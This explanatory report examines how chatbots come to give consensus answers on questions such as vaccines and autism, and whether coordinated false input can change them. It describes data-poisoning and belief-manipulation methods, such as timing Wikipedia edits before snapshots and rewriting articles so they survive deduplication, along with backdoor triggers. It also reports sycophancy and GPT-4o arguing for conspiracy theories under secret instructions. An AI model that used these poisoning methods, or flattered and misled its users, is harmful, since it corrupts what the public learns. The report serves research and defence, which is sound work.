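# How chatbots reproduce scientific consensus on contested questions, and whether coordinated false input can change their answers

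## How a chatbot's answer is formed and what consensus means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model. This is a statistical model of text that generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People ask chatbots the kinds of factual questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia, including some that divide the public. On climate change, vaccines or the result of a disputed election, chatbots mostly give the consensus answer, meaning the one held by most qualified experts or their representative bodies.

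A chatbot's answer depends on decisions about which text to train on, which draft answers to reward and which web pages to fetch. No part of the software looks up what experts think. Outsiders can influence all of these decisions to some degree, so a government, a propaganda outfit or a group of coordinated users could try to change the answer, and some have tried. It remains unclear whether enough false material would change chatbots' answers to well-documented questions, or only to obscure ones where little else contradicts it.

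### One question, followed through training and search

Expert opinion on whether vaccines cause autism, for example, is about as settled as medical opinion gets. The claim that they do took off after a 1998 study in *The Lancet* that later turned out to be fraudulent, as the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) told reporters in UNifeed's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025). The WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the evidence several times between 2002 and 2012 and never found support for a causal link, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the committee examined 31 newer studies in November 2025 and reached the same conclusion. A 2026 study of the health records of more than 2.5 million US children found no association between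 a first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine before age two and an autism diagnosis, according to Technology Networks' *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds*.

The public is less sure. KFF, a US health-policy organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults, and Observador's *Estudo conclui que quem usa IA para dicas de saúde* (2026) gives the results: 20% of people who never ask AI tools for health advice thought it definitely or probably true that the MMR vaccine causes autism, against 35% of those who ask at least weekly. (This doesn't show that chatbots spread the myth. The survey did not cover which chatbots people used, and people who distrust doctors may simply be likelier to ask a chatbot.)

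In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly text scraped from the web. On whether vaccines cause autism, that text includes journal abstracts, public-health pages and encyclopedia articles, as well as anti-vaccine blogs and forum threads. The model learns probabilities for what text comes next, rather than a verdict on the question. These probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text, so "no" is a likely continuation of an opening that reads like a paediatrics textbook, while "yes" becomes more likely if the opening reads like an anti-vaccine forum. Developers can shift these probabilities by giving some sources more weight. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that they often do this with Wikipedia.

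Imitation of this kind also reproduces popular errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, and put them mainly to models that had little training beyond imitation. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for a human participant. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, GPT-3 replied that global warming is a hoax. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, presumably because they imitated web text more closely. The 58% does not measure truthfulness on ordinary questions, because for over half of the set Lin and colleagues had first discarded questions that GPT-3 reliably got right. The models are also long obsolete. But the same mechanism still applies to any model trained mainly by imitation, and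 developers later did roughly what the paper proposed, which was to train models further on some goal other than imitating web text.

That further training is **post-training**. The developer first trains the model on example answers and then on judgements of its own answers. These are often preference comparisons, which record which of two answers a rater preferred. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the developer uses its scores to train the chatbot. For the vaccine question, this stage mostly selects among the kinds of writer that the model can already imitate. If raters prefer replies that sound like a careful doctor to ones that sound like a forum post, the model learns to answer like a careful doctor by default. In the pretraining text, careful doctors overwhelmingly write that vaccines do not cause autism.

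Developers also write instructions for how a model should answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, calls for confidence in proportion to the evidence, even where that conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". Developers give some instructions without training the model, by placing a text called the system prompt before every conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the system prompt can affect answers substantially but not reliably.

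**Retrieval** happens only when someone asks a question. The program fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This text can supply news from after training, and it can also override what the model learned in training. The clearest example is a chatbot on America.gov, a site the White House launched in autumn 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites, including that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a change to a CDC page on autism. The page now includes the sentence "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim." Other CDC pages still report that studies find no link between vaccines and autism.

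In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes sending the chatbot 37 questions. On vaccines and autism, it quoted the CDC's old and new wording and added that health officials in New York and Colorado consider the new wording inconsistent with the research, but it did not give its own answer. The same underlying models would probably have answered with a plain "no" from their training alone, though Gounder did not test this.

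### Which questions have a consensus answer

The answer to the vaccine question is an expert fact because specialists agree on it, much of the public does not, and readers can learn the specialists' view from reviews and statements by their representative bodies. Human-caused climate change is also an expert fact.

Political facts that anyone can check work differently. Who won an election, what a statute provides or whether a rule is in force are matters of record, and nobody needs a poll of experts to settle them. Gounder's test happens to contain a good example. In December 2025 the CDC dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge paused the committee vote behind that decision, which put the old recommendation back in force while the government appeals. Gounder asked about the shot in three ways. Each time, CBS News reports,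 the chatbot relied on the December documents and left out the court order. The answer was wrong, and the court's order is enough to prove it. (Whether the shot is a good idea for every newborn is a separate, medical question.)

On value questions, such as whether abortion should be legal or how strict gun laws should be, experts can say what a given law is likely to do, but they have no special standing on whether the result is worth it. No representative body could settle such a question by issuing a statement. Anthropic makes this distinction in its own rules, under which Claude should be factually accurate on every topic but should present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI gave a related reason in March 2026 for having its models follow a published chain of command. It wrote that training them to choose which instructions to obey based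 on OpenAI's own view of the social good would leave the company "adjudicating morality".

A model's answer can be judged against a consensus on expert facts and checkable political facts, because a standard exists outside the model. Value questions have no such standard, but researchers can still measure whether a model treats opposing sides alike. Anthropic did this with 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposite political positions, while acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A model that drifts towards one side on abortion has not become less accurate in the way that a model endorsing the autism claim has. Many questions involve both facts and values. For example, whether schools should require the MMR vaccine depends partly on its safety, which has a consensus answer, and partly on parental freedom, which does not.

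Even on matters of expert fact, consensus is easy to confuse with popular opinion or official statements. It differs from the majority opinion online, as the GPT-3 answers show. What is common online also differs from what most people believe, since one prolific author can write more than ten thousand people who only read. Official statements can change when the research does not, as happened when one cabinet member ordered a change to the CDC page.

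Consensus can also differ from truth. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, so a chatbot that gave the consensus answer in 1930 would have been wrong. In practice, researchers who want to score answers for truth have to rely on something close to consensus. Lin and colleagues tried to measure literal truth about the world by attaching a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page, to each question. An outside checker still disagreed with them on 7% of a sample. On vaccines and climate, the expert bodies agree with the evidence, which makes consensus a good stand-in for truth but also makes it hard to tell from outside whether a model's answers reflect the evidence or the institutions' positions. The evidence and the institutions disagree only in unusual cases like the CDC page.

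### Where coordinated input can enter

Coordinated inauthentic input is text, votes or ratings that one organised actor produces and passes off as coming independently from many people. Thousands of worried parents posting about vaccines don't count, because they are many people writing what they believe. Kennedy's change to the CDC page altered what a chatbot told its users and came from a single actor, but it doesn't count either, because he made it openly on an official site. Flooding means publishing or submitting enough coordinated material to change the balance of what a model learns from or retrieves.

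Such material can enter through training documents, which anyone can publish. Zhang and colleagues note that a single person can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on a website. They cite an earlier conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits just before the site's periodic snapshots, which developers use for training. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately places material in training data to change the resulting model.

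False input can also enter through feedback, if an attacker can supply ratings or votes that the developer trains on. Zhang and colleagues consider tampering at this stage more powerful but less practical, because companies often check their post-training data by hand. That is less reassuring when the feedback comes from ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up.

The remaining way to influence an answer is through retrieved pages. An attacker needs only a page that the search system picks when a user asks the question, and does not have to get anything into the training data. The effect can begin as soon as the search system indexes the page, and should end when the page disappears or drops in the ranking.

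### Backdoors and belief shifts

Public discussion of poisoned models conflates two different results, backdoors and belief shifts. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. *Setting the Trap* (2023), a paper on defences, explains that the model performs normally on all other prompts. A belief shift is a change in the model's answers to ordinary questions on a subject, with no trigger needed.

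Zhang and colleagues produced attacks with and without a trigger in the same series of models. In one of their backdoor attacks, the trigger made the model emit gibberish, and without the trigger its output was indistinguishable from a clean model's on their measure. Their "belief manipulation" attack had no trigger. They planted dialogues asserting falsehoods, for instance that California is larger than Texas, to mislead every user who asked. A propagandist needs an attack that works without a trigger, because people asking about vaccines and autism won't type a secret phrase first.

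The best-known recent finding on poisoning concerns backdoors. In its pretraining experiments, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Even specialists do not always separate backdoors from other poisoning attacks. The same paper lists Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation as a backdoor attack, although it is the only one of their four attacks without a trigger.

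Shifting a model's beliefs may be harder than planting a backdoor. A backdoor's rare trigger string appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. When a poisoned document claims that vaccines cause autism, the model also learns from everything else in the training data on the subject. If this reasoning is right, the number of poisoned documents needed to shift a belief should grow with the amount of good material on the question, and the number that suffices for a backdoor is a poor guide to how many are needed.

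### Robustness as something to measure

The claim that a chatbot is "robust" or "vulnerable" to propaganda is testable only if it specifies how much coordinated input, through which channel, changes the answer to which kind of question, and for how long. A tester can ask a question in many phrasings and record the share of consensus answers, $s(0)$, then repeat this after an amount $d$ of false input to get $s(d)$. The effect is the drop $s(0) - s(d)$. The model is robust on that question, for that channel and up to that amount, if the drop stays below a limit fixed beforehand.

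The belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this template. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million of 100 billion tokens. They tested 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For each comparison, they wrote 50 phrasings, used 40 in the poisoned dialogues and kept 10 for testing, so that a model could not succeed by reciting what it had seen. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The effect measurably survived post-training. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards, and questions such as "which is larger, Texas or California?" attract far less text than vaccines do.

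Any estimate of how much false input an attack needs should state its unit. An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data requires more documents as the training set grows, while one that needs a fixed number of documents takes no more effort as models grow. For feedback, the natural unit is votes or ratings, and for retrieval it is the number of planted pages among those fetched. How long the effect lasts also varies. The effect of poisoned pretraining data lasts at least as long as the model trained on it, unless later training removes it.

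A chatbot that is robust in this sense should still change its answer when good new evidence warrants it. If new studies overturned the consensus on some vaccine, a chatbot that kept its old answer would be failing its users, so a fair test plants claims already known to be false. Good documentation does not protect an answer by itself. Few medical questions have more written about them than vaccines and autism, yet on America.gov, where sources were limited to the government's own, one altered page was enough to change the answer from "no" to one that gave no verdict.

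## What chatbots answer when experts agree and the public is divided

The chatbot on America.gov did not say whether vaccines cause autism, but it drew on unusually narrow sources. Mainstream chatbots draw on a much wider range of text and generally give the experts' answer to questions like this one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) quotes a review that found little sign of ChatGPT acting as a "bullshit generator", at least on "high-profile and heavily discussed scientific issues". Results are more mixed on other questions, and some widely reported studies seem to contradict the general pattern.

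### A simulation of political conversations

On 28 March 2026 the *Financial Times* published an analysis by data journalist John Burn-Murdoch of which way chatbots push people who discuss politics with them. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' policy preferences and beliefs. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov polling data on which party's supporters prefer which chatbot.

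Every chatbot moved the simulated users away from the most extreme positions. beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reproduces the main finding that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. So Grok pushed most users rightwards but pulled conservative hardliners back towards the centre, while the other three pushed most users leftwards but pulled left-wing hardliners back. On average, hardliners on both sides moved towards the centre even when the chatbot knew their politics.

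James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, attacked the design in UnHerd (2026). The simulated users were themselves language models, and nobody has established that one model's reaction to another predicts a person's. He also objected to how Burn-Murdoch turned each exchange into a change of opinion. By Rosen-Birch's account, the simulated user's final position was a weighted average,

$$u_{\text{after}} = 0.8\,u_{\text{before}} + 0.2\,m,$$

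where $u$ is the user's position and $m$ is the position in the chatbot's reply. If a user starts at 10 on a ten-point scale and the reply sits at 6, the user ends at 9.2. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% with a study in *Science*, the same one that LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises. Rosen-Birch replies that the researchers in that study had told their models to persuade people, and that their results don't support a universal 20% shift.

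The formula builds in part of the result. Simulated users can only move towards the chatbot, so none get annoyed and harden their views, and the size of the movement is an assumption. But the formula does not determine $m$. A chatbot that echoed its user would give $m = u$ and move nobody. Since hardliners moved inwards even when the chatbot knew their politics, its replies must on average have been more moderate than their views. Rosen-Birch's other complaint, that Burn-Murdoch ignored chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), therefore looks unfair. The analysis is decent evidence of how chatbots reply to partisans, but it does not reliably show what partisans believe afterwards.

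Burn-Murdoch's analysis is weaker evidence about expert consensus than it may look. He describes the chatbots' positions as "moderate and expert-aligned", but a moderate position is not always the one experts hold. Many of his topics are value questions, which have no expert answer, while on vaccines and autism an answer halfway between the two camps would be wrong. Chatbots are also not always neutral on value questions. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when Danes ask whom to vote for.

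The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that around one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for answers during the 2024 general election. It also found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine.

### Fact-checks on X

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent to xAI's Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. The requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

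*@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, and on the remaining third or so they differed less starkly. In a comparison with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%.

The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, and a bot could hardly be expected to do much better than that, so the meaningful shortfall in these numbers is about 6 to 10 percentage points. Versions of Grok queried directly, outside X, did better than the public bot, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. The public bot was presumably less accurate because of something in its set-up, perhaps its instructions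 or the model version behind it.

The modest agreement also reflects what people ask about. A new viral post often has no consensus answer yet, and Grok typically replies within about a minute of the request. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents incorrect fact-checks from the first days of that war. One case is an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that reached over 6.8 million views. A chatbot that fails on such a video may still answer reliably on vaccines, which researchers have studied for decades.

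Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters did in earlier research. Grok did this even though the people asking it for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, seeing a chatbot's fact-check made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

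### Why a health audit found half the answers problematic

For an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each subject, and two experts per subject rated the answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in total. The chatbots answered confidently throughout and refused to answer only twice.

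Tiller's team wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get a bad answer, and the team acknowledges that it may have overestimated the problem. Closed questions often had a single correct answer in line with the scientific consensus, while open-ended ones usually called for a list. The open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is roughly what one would expect if a single bad item can spoil a list.

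The results also differed sharply by subject. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Vaccines attract plenty of misinformation, but official and scientific sources have published far more text rebutting it than they have for the average claim about sports supplements. This may make chatbots less likely to repeat false claims about vaccines, but the audit did not test this explanation.

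Older studies with plainer questions found ChatGPT much more accurate. In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on the WHO's list of 11 vaccination myths, and two expert raters found the answers 85.4% accurate. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, also from 2023, reviewers rated 96.9% of ChatGPT's answers on 13 common cancer myths accurate. According to PsyPost, Tiller's team also audited ChatGPT 3.5, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. The choice of topics, the wording of the questions and the raters' standards probably account for most of it.

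How strictly researchers mark answers can greatly change the headline figure. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the US midterm elections were flawed in an evaluation by Forum AI, which collected more than 12,500 expert judgements. (The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts.) A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so a correct answer with one such citation would count towards the 90%. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. A model that chose "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" would have the wrong label, even though it had recognised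 that the claim was false.

Chatbots also cite sources poorly. When Tiller's team asked for scientific sources, the median reference list was 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A chatbot can correctly answer that vaccines don't cause autism and then invent a supporting paper, because generating a plausible citation is easier than recalling a real one exactly. Web search helps, but the chatbot may pick unreliable pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

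The audit's overall figure of 49.6% is also out of date. Tiller's team tested ChatGPT 3.5 (from November 2022), Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The ranking of subjects is more likely than the overall figure to hold for current chatbots, because it depends less on how good the model is and more on what people have written about each subject.

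### The argument that chatbots pull people together

Several writers think that chatbots will partly reverse what social media did to public opinion. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this case early in 2026 in *Pro-social media*, which distinguishes "diverging" media, which give people more accounts of the world and more varied ones, from "converging" media, which give them a shared account. He classes the printing press and social media as diverging, and mid-century American network television as converging. He considers chatbots converging too, because a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it a lot of context.

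His main example is the killing of Renee Good, a driver in Minneapolis, by an immigration agent. Users on X asked Grok to analyse the video, and it replied that Good had not been trying to run the agent over. This displeased many conservatives, who might have expected more sympathy from a chatbot owned by Elon Musk. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. (These answers concern one event from video and witness accounts, so they show agreement between models better than agreement with experts.)

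In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Dan Williams goes further than Matthews, who is mostly interested in whether people get the same answer. Williams claims that they will increasingly get the experts' answer. He calls chatbots a "technocratising" force, and Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as expecting them to "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, welcomes the prospect on the grounds that chatbots favour sources that elites consider credible.

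The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* argues that chatbots tend to resemble each other because of who makes them. Anyone can post on social media, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they use overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers. Training also pushes all the models towards mainstream sources and answers. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that AI companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers and would stop paying for a model that gave flattering but false ones.

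Some evidence suggests that X users are shifting from crowdsourced fact-checking to chatbots. X's Community Notes system lets users write corrections, which appear under a post only if enough other users rate them helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, and 84.4% of them had no note of any kind. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's introduction with a projection from the three months before, and found fewer contributors, notes and ratings than projected. The comparison can't rule out other causes, but the decline is consistent with users asking one company's model for a verdict instead of working one out among themselves.

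Still, models agree with each other less than Matthews's example suggests. Grok and Perplexity agreed on barely half of the posts that both rated, and they contradicted each other on about one in seven. His claim seems most likely to hold for questions where the evidence is plentiful and one-sided, which include vaccines and climate change but exclude much of the news.

### Objections to the argument

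Matthews accepts that a shared answer can be wrong. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses. Network television gave Americans a common picture of the world partly by leaving things out. The Argument makes a similar concession but argues that chatbots' errors at least lean towards the mainstream and away from the fringe. That claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and Tiller's results cast some doubt on it, since about a fifth of the answers to questions designed to elicit misinformation were highly problematic. Convergence also makes each error more harmful, because a mistake in one popular model reaches all its users at once.

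Another worry is that chatbots will learn to flatter users. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel compare today's AI companies to the early Facebook. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at an annualised rate of over $100 million. A company that sells adverts earns more when users stay longer, and people may stay longer with a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI states that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is in gradual design choices, as with Facebook's news feed, rather than in advertisers buying particular answers.

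Chatbots can be sycophantic. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, fed opinionated statements to five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree, though to different degrees. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) describes a study of personal dilemmas from an online forum, in which AI models were twice as likely as humans to endorse the user's behaviour. Much of this evidence concerns opinions and personal conduct, and a model might easily tell someone that he was right to skip his sister's wedding without telling him that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Brady and Finkel's argument about adverts is a forecast. They give no evidence that adverts have changed any factual answer so far, and Kotran's point about business customers is a reason to expect the opposite.

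Long conversations are a more serious concern because the model's input increasingly consists of what the user has written and the model's earlier replies agreeing with the user. Two users who start with the same chatbot can therefore end up getting very different answers. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts Burn-Murdoch's findings with an article on "AI psychosis", and Matthews says his biggest doubt about his own theory is chatbots' support for users' delusions. He suspects this happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, but admits that he doesn't know. The health audit and the fact-checks on X rely on individual answers, so they would not detect changes over a long conversation.

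Finally, a chatbot that normally gives the consensus answer can argue against it when instructed. Costello and colleagues asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a model that had secret instructions to argue either for or against it. About 91% of the chosen theories were false according to an automated fact-check. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

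| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, model arguing for | Change in belief, model arguing against | Share of false claims, model arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

GPT-4o was on average about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them when it wasn't instructed to be accurate. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model agreed to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. Debunking did produce large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than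 they had at the start.

The third row of the table matters most for how fixed a consensus answer is. A single instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's success in promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. The instruction could only work because the model could already distinguish claims that were likely to be true from those that weren't, well enough to act on the difference. GPT-4o still had its training on the evidence when it argued for chemtrails, but its instructions determined whether it used that training. Any business that builds a chatbot on another company's model can put such instructions in the system prompt, though the model may refuse to follow them. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies when Costello and colleagues tested it.

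## How training data and feedback produce mainstream answers

GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories when instructed to, but chatbots without such instructions usually give answers that match expert opinion. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) attributes this default to how developers train the models. He says a language model picks from a distribution of possible answers that it learned from the internet, books, papers and code. Training gives common, consistent answers the highest probability in that distribution, which he calls the model's "consensus". He adds that it "isn't a vote of experts", so the most probable answer could in principle differ from the expert answer.

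### What next-token training rewards

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over the training text,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $q$ is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose a context $c$ occurs $n(c)$ times in the data and a continuation $y$ follows it $n(c,y)$ times. The loss is lowest when

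$$q(y \mid c) = \frac{n(c,y)}{n(c)}.$$

If 70 out of 100 answers to a question about vaccines and autism in the training text are "no", a model minimizes its loss by giving "no" a probability of 70%. Giving "no" nearly all the probability would raise the loss, because each of the other 30 answers would add a large penalty. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

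Most questions people type never appeared word for word in the training data, so the model generalises from similar contexts. Its answer therefore depends not only on how often a claim appears in the training data but also on the question's wording and apparent source.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined successive versions of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. How often a fact appeared in that data strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, in every language tested, and the relationship emerged early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) counted mentions more carefully and found the same tendency, but concluded that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets.

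Frequency also seems to make an answer more resistant to contrary text in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models prompts that wrongly paired a country such as Poland with a city such as London. The more often the country appeared in the training data, the more likely the models were to give the memorised answer anyway, though the effect varied in strength between models.

### How developers change the counts

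Before training a model on web pages, developers remove duplicates, filter out pages that look low in quality, and include the sources they value more than once. Suppose a web crawl contains 1,000 pages on some question, of which 300 give the consensus answer and 700 the contrary one. If 401 of the contrary pages are copies of a single article, removing the duplicates would leave 300 pages on each side.

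| Step | Consensus pages | Contrary pages | Consensus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crawl | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Keep one copy of the duplicated article | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Filter out 30 consensus and 120 contrary pages | 270 | 180 | 60% |
| Show 50 encyclopedia and journal pages four times each | 420 | 180 | 70% |

The consensus answer goes from a minority to a clear majority, although nobody checked a single claim about the question itself.

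Real filters don't check whether claims are true either. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes how FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of filtered web pages, is scored for quality. The language model Llama 3 rated 450,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. On a subject where experts publish a lot, this scoring probably favours the consensus answer, because experts write much of the text that resembles a textbook. But a well-organised page claiming that vaccines cause autism could outscore a badly written forum post that correctly denies it.

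Encyclopedias also get extra weight. Late in pretraining, developers often switch to a smaller selection of higher-quality text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the largest such selection for OLMo 2, at 300 billion tokens, included its Wikipedia data four times. For the next version, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that repeating the better documents more often consistently produced better models than simply discarding the weaker ones. The team set the proportions of different topics in a separate step.

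Deduplication removes repeated copies of mainstream material as well as propaganda. If hundreds of news sites reprint a WHO press release, only one copy or a few remain. A propagandist may therefore achieve little by posting one article on a thousand sites, but a thousand rewritten versions are more likely to remain in the training data.

### Frequency, source quality or consistency

A text's style can modestly affect which facts a model favors, even when conflicting facts appear equally often in its training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces, and each set appeared in five texts written in one style. After further training on these texts, Llama 2 gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7% of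 test statements. It favored facts from correctly spelled texts over those from misspelled ones 59.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues then investigated where such preferences come from. They attached invented newspaper names to some biographies and arranged for one group of newspapers to agree with most of the other texts. The model then favoured that group's claims, even about people no other text described. When both groups had equal support, it favoured neither. Models may therefore favour sources that look reliable partly because similar sources agreed with the rest of the training data. This normally helps accurate sources, but it can also help anyone who imitates a newspaper's style.

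There is less evidence that models learn to favour particular websites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learn more efficiently when each training page comes with its web address, and suggested that they might be learning to prioritise useful sources. However, labels giving each page's topic worked about as well, so the benefit may not come from identifying the source.

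The most direct recent test of consistency is by Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule generated all the errors for each type of problem, so that they were wrong in a consistent way. He then measured

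$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum covers every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

When the false solutions contained random errors, his main 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. When they followed the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter. The same contrast held in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, that figure rose to 90%.

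Correct answers had a small advantage over scattered errors and generally none over systematic ones. One exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, which left the correct solution at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He originally argued that correct answers have an advantage because they are easier to compress, but withdrew the claim after his control experiments failed to support it.

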